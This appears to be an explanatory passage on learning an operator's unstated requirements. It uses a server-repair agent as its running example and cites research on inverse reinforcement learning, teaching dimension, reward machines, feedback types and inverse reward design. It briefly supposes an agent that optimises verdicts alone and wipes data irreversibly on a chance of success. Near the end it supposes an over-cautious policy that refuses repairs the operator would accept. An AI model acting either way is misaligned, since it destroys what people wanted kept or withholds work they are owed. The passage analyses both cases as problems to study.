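On the servers where only four outcomes could occur, the repair agent's verdicts left six plain lists of required features possible: "F", "A", "F and A", "F and D", "A and D", and "F, A and D". To narrow these down, the agent needs an outcome that satisfies some of the lists but not others. Suppose it gets permission to change the monitoring software and moves to servers where alarms sometimes break and disks have no spare copy. It can now produce three outcomes it couldn't before. The operator still wants "F and D".

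| New outcome | Remaining lists that accept it | Verdict | Lists left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm silent, fault unrepaired, data intact | "A", "A and D" | unresolved | 4 |
| Fault repaired, alarm sounding, data intact | "F", "F and D" | resolved | 2 |
| Fault repaired, alarm silent, data lost | "F" | unresolved | 1 |

Three verdicts are enough only because the agent assumes the operator has a plain list in mind. If it had kept all 4,096 conditions that fitted its earlier record, each verdict would have halved them, leaving 512 after all three.

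Two of these tests do some damage. Muting the alarm leaves a broken server with no warning, and the last test destroys data. The agent can't replace the last test with a safer one, because only an outcome with lost data can show whether D is on the operator's list. An operator who cares about her data would forbid that test. A rehearsal on a server full of junk files might not help either, since she may not mind losing junk.

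### Choosing the test that splits the candidates most evenly

Before producing an outcome, the agent can count how many of its candidate problems the outcome would solve. If it would solve all of them, or none, the verdict can't distinguish between them. Most of Wason's students ran into this when they tried only numbers that fitted both their rule and his.

Suppose there are N equally likely candidates and k of them accept the outcome. The average number left after the verdict is

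(k² + (N − k)²) / N

If the six candidates are equally likely, the average number left after a test is about 4.3 when one candidate accepts, 3.3 when two accept, and 3 when three accept. The best test is therefore the one that splits the candidates most evenly, which also gives the most bits of information.

Under this rule, the agent would start with the data loss when choosing among the six lists. A repaired server with a silent alarm and no data counts as resolved under "F", "A" and "F and A", but not under the three lists that include D. If the result is "unresolved", testing a repair with the alarm still sounding would leave only "F and D", so the agent would finish in two tests instead of three.

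However, that saving is luck, because both orders take 2⅔ tests when averaged over all six lists, the lowest average any order can achieve. The agent therefore loses nothing on average by leaving the data until last, and by then it has only one question left, which it could ask the operator.

An even split isn't always available, as the search for one exact combination of 20 settings showed.

### When a teacher picks the examples

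A helpful operator could choose the outcomes herself and show the agent her verdict on each. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns defined the *teaching dimension* to measure how much this can help. It is the number of labelled examples that a perfect teacher needs to rule out all the alternatives to the candidate that is hardest to teach.

One example is enough to distinguish "F" from the other five lists. A repaired server with a sounding alarm and no data, marked "resolved", rules them all out. Identifying "F and D" takes two examples, and identifying "F, A and D" takes three, one for each feature whose absence would make her reject the outcome. The teaching dimension is therefore 3.

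Teaching can take far fewer examples than searching. An operator who wants one exact combination of 20 settings can show it to the agent and mark it "resolved", whereas an agent searching alone may need 1,048,575 attempts. But this works only if the agent knows that exactly one combination is acceptable. If it must also consider that no combination is acceptable, teaching it that takes 1,048,576 failures, because any combination the operator leaves out might be the acceptable one. And if the agent considers every way of sorting the repair example's 16 outcomes into successes and failures, even a perfect teacher has to show it all 16.

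The teacher also has to know which candidates the learner is considering. Ordinary verdicts come from an operator who judges whatever the agent happens to produce, not from such a teacher.

### Choosing where an expert works

An observer may be able to choose the conditions in which an expert acts, though not what she does. Cao and colleagues' theorem about two noisy experts required environments that differed enough. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer design the environments and watch what an optimal expert does in each.

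They distinguish ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can, such as the scale of the rewards and any constant added to all of them. They compare the choice of scale to measuring in cents instead of dollars, and fix it by making the worst state worth 0 and the best worth 1. They also set aside experts who value every state equally. The remaining ambiguity, *experimental unidentifiability*, comes from having watched the expert in too few environments.

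If the observer can make any action lead anywhere, Amin and Singh's method removes this as follows:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the expert either stay in one or move to the other. Keep the preferred state from each pair and repeat until the best state is left, then find the worst one in the same way.
2. In each of the other states, let the expert either stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst one otherwise.
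3. Lower p if she gambles and raise it if she stays, halving the possible range each time.

If a state is worth 0.3, the expert will take the gamble at p = 0.5, refuse it at 0.25, and take it at 0.375. The state's reward is the value of p at which she is indifferent between taking and refusing the gamble. The observer can run this search in all the states at once, so finding every reward to within 0.01 takes at most 15 environments for 16 states and only 27 for 1,024. One experiment can reveal more than a verdict because the observer sees the expert's choice in every state, while a verdict gives one bit about a whole attempt.

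Real observers can rarely redesign the world this freely. For a limited menu of environments, Amin and Singh suggest a greedy rule of picking the environment that would rule out the most reward functions if the expert's behaviour were as uninformative as possible. They prove that this rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. Calculating the choice exactly is usually impractical, so in their simulations they randomly sampled environments and reward functions.

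In those simulations, the observer could add walls to a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With only one maze to learn from, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square's reward.

### Tasks that depend on what came before

Some conditions depend on the order of events, as with the operator who wanted the same method used on two servers. Researchers describe such tasks with a *reward machine*, a small diagram of a task's stages and the events that move it from one stage to the next. For example, a warehouse robot must visit the pick-up point before the drop-off point, and the reward for reaching the drop-off point depends on whether it has picked something up.

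In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) tried to recover the stages from an expert's behaviour. Their learner isn't given the rewards, the stages or which places matter. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different stages, so the learner can rule out every machine that puts them in the same stage.

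The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the learner has to choose which ones to ask about. Shehab and colleagues' method samples the surviving machines and looks for pairs of histories that about half of the sampled machines put in the same stage and half put in different stages.

They tested it on a robot patrolling four rooms in a fixed order. Histories of up to six steps left 1,152 candidate machines. The learner then asked about at most 250 pairs for each step it added. By the time the histories were 13 steps long, it had narrowed the candidates to the correct 36 in 96.6% of trials. Those 36 differed only in the names of their stages and places. A learner that asked about random pairs still had an average of 378 candidates at that length. Using every history up to nine steps gave the same answer, but took about twice as long and needed 24.76 gigabytes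 to store the informative pairs, compared with 0.147 gigabytes when the learner asked about pairs.

This learner asks how an expert would act, and the method assumes exact answers. An agent that receives only verdicts could use a similar idea by making two attempts that start differently but end the same way. If it patches the second server with method X both times, and the verdict changes with whether it used X or Y on the first server, the operator's condition must depend on the earlier choice.

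### What richer feedback would settle

The operator could also give the agent more than a verdict. Suppose the agent is still on the servers where only four outcomes can occur, and sometimes has to wipe the main disk and restore it from the spare copy. Several kinds of feedback would leave fewer than six lists, without any new outcome:

| Feedback | Lists left |
|---|---|
| "Resolved" or "unresolved" | All six |
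| Which of two outcomes is better | All six |
| One point for each requirement met | "F and D", "A and D" |
| Approval of each step that helps | "F and D", "A and D", "F, A and D" |
| Every unmet requirement, named after each failure | "F", "F and D" |
| The instruction "keep the data intact" | "F and D", "A and D", "F, A and D" |

*Graded scores* can reveal a requirement that the agent has never violated. An unrepaired server with a sounding alarm gets one point under "F and D", because the data are intact, but none under "F". However, the agent has to know that each requirement is worth one point, and it would draw the wrong conclusion if the operator gave a point for effort. The scores also can't separate F from A, because the two always occur together.

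*Step-by-step feedback* gives information about states that exist only during the repair. If the operator approves of restoring the disk, that shows she minds the data being gone, even though the data are always there at the end. It doesn't show whether she wants the data or just likes to see the procedure followed. Jia and colleagues' results on total rewards also showed that feedback on each step doesn't always save many attempts.

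An explanation of each failure has the opposite weakness to a score. The operator names the fault as the problem, which rules out "A", but she has no reason to mention data that are always intact. An agent given both scores and explanations would narrow the candidates to "F and D" without having to lose any data.

*Comparisons* don't help here because all six lists rank the four outcomes in the same way. They are more useful when the operator likes some successes more than others, which verdicts can't show. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, studied how many comparisons it takes to learn everything that comparisons can reveal. Suppose an attempt consists of one step with 16 options, and the judge never errs. A learner that fixes its questions in advance may have to ask about all 120 pairs. One that chooses each question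 after hearing the last answer only has to sort the options, which takes at most 49 comparisons with a standard method. If the judge could state the exact probability of preferring one option to another, 15 answers would be enough to find the differences between all 16 options' rewards.

Drago and colleagues prove that when the judge never errs, omitting even one necessary comparison can make the worst-case error as large as the rewards allow. Even a complete set of such comparisons does not determine the scale of the rewards or their starting point, so the agent would learn which repairs the operator prefers but not which are good enough to accept.

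Prior work finds that the most efficient questions for a judge whose errors follow a logistic pattern are about nearly tied options. It suggests that this may be a limitation of the model, since one would expect a clear preference to be more informative.

*Language*, unlike the other signals, lets a person describe an outcome without anyone having to produce it. "Keep the data intact" rules out three of the six lists at no risk. But the words may be vague, and the agent still wouldn't know whether a ten-minute-old backup counts as intact.

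### An instruction and a demonstration together

An unclear instruction and an unclear demonstration can sometimes clarify each other. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. Someone guides the arm along a curved path and says, "Stay away." The instruction leaves out what to avoid, and the path might be curved for several reasons, but if the curve goes around the laptop, the speaker probably meant the laptop.

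Hwang and colleagues used a language model to make this inference by comparing the demonstrated path with the shortest one. The model then marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene mattered for the clarified instruction. During training, they penalised the learned reward function if its output changed when they altered a number marked irrelevant. This worked better than deleting those numbers, because the model sometimes marked them wrongly.

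The method was up to 15% better than earlier methods that combined language with demonstrations at predicting which of two paths a simulated user would prefer, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. On a real robot, the gap in quality between the paths it chose and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method.

In a test with only six simple preferences, the language model clarified vague instructions correctly 76.4% of the time. Clarification raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for its choice of relevant numbers from 0.670 to 0.783. The score was 0.882 when the instructions were clear from the start.

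Of the numbers the model marked as relevant, the share that really were relevant rose from 53% to 71%. But the share of all relevant numbers that it found fell slightly, from 91% to 88%. The second figure matters more for someone trying to discover an unstated requirement, because the robot learns to ignore any requirement the model misses. Hwang and colleagues recommend refining the model's choice with feedback from people, and note that they tested the method only on fairly constrained tasks.

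### Acting before the question is settled

The agent often has to act while several candidates remain. It can go ahead if it can reach an outcome that counts as success under all of them. A repaired server with a silent alarm and intact data counts as success under all six lists, so if the agent can produce that outcome, its uncertainty is harmless in the sense that Skalse and colleagues describe.

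The difficulty comes when no such outcome is available. Suppose the agent has narrowed the lists to "F" and "F and D", then encounters the failing disk, whose fault it can clear only by wiping the data.

| Action | If she wants "F" | If she wants "F and D" |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the disk and clear the fault | resolved | unresolved |
| Leave the fault and keep the data | unresolved | unresolved |

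An agent that cared only about verdicts would wipe the disk, because wiping it might succeed and leaving the fault is certain to fail. It would have no reason for caution, since a repair that someone else can finish tomorrow and a loss that nobody can reverse both get the verdict "unresolved".

To be cautious, the agent needs some idea of how bad each mistake would be. Suppose leaving a fault unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and destroying data that the operator wanted does 100. If p is the probability that she cares about the data, wiping the disk does 100p units of harm on average and leaving it does 1 − p. Wiping is better only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%. The agent that considered each extra requirement half as likely had p = ⅓, so it should leave the disk alone.

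It could also ask the operator. If the time and annoyance of a question count as a loss of 0.2 to her, and she answers reliably, asking is the best choice whenever p is between 0.2% and 80%. Her answer replaces the test that would have destroyed the data. But people's answers about hypothetical cases don't always match what they would say when the case arises, so a verdict on a real loss would still be better evidence.

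### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a robot to work out where it should be cautious. The robot treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what she wants, rather than as a definition of it. The function is good evidence of what she wants in the situations she had in mind when she wrote it, and very weak evidence of what she wants in any others.

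In their main example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive across lava if that is the shortest route. But the environment she designed the function for had no lava, so adding a lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour there. A robot that knows this can infer that she might have wanted the penalty.

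The calculation assumes that the designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour that she would like in the training environment:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

Here V is the average value, by her real standards, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. A larger β means she is better at writing reward functions. The robot then uses the written reward to infer the probability of each possible intended reward. Doing this exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward function she might have written, so the researchers used approximations. One treats her reward function as if it were a set of demonstrations in the training environment and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them.

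A robot that knows it is uncertain about the reward may still cross the lava if it maximizes expected reward. Suppose crossing an unfamiliar square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and each step reduces the reward by 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses the square, while the detour takes 8 steps and avoids it. The square is worth 0 on average, so the direct route has an expected reward of −4, which is better than the detour's −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The direct route could yield −14, so the robot takes the detour.

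In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did worse when the robot first classified each square as a familiar kind of terrain, because it could then mistake lava for the target.

The same caution makes the robot avoid things its designer would have liked. If the unfamiliar square had been worth +10, the direct route would have been worth 6, and the detour would have earned the robot 14 less. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expect that robots will need to ask their designers further questions instead of always acting cautiously. Their method can also fail if the intended reward isn't among the ones the robot considers, or if designers make systematic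 mistakes that the model doesn't allow for.

If the operator wrote her check for servers with spare disks, the lack of a test for data loss shows only that she didn't need one on those servers. The repair agent can't infer from it that she would accept data loss on other servers.

### How bad could the worst case be?

Inverse reward design requires a probability for each candidate. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume only that the true reward function r is somewhere in the set that fits the feedback. For each possible decision x, they find the largest loss that any of these reward functions would give it, and then choose the decision for which this is smallest:

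minimise over x: max over r of Loss(r, x)

They criticise the usual practice of picking any reward function that fits and treating it as the true one, because this gives no guarantee and no estimate of how wrong the result might be.

In their example, a learner has six pieces of feedback about how much Alice likes passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a road. The learner has to estimate how strongly she prefers one way of driving to another. The reward functions that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking one of these reward functions arbitrarily could be wrong by up to 1.64. The true answer was 0.39.

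The guarantee is still weak. The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so it doesn't show which way of driving Alice prefers, let alone by how much. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that even the smallest worst-case error may be too large to act on. The learner must then get more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. Its choice still has a known maximum error, which an arbitrary choice would not.

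Caution also rules out more actions as the number of candidates grows. With the six lists, an agent that avoided every outcome they disagreed on would refuse to finish a repair if the alarm was broken and kept sounding, even though our operator would have been happy with that outcome. With all 4,096 conditions, half the candidates reject any given outcome that the agent hasn't yet tried, so the same policy would stop it from ever doing anything new.
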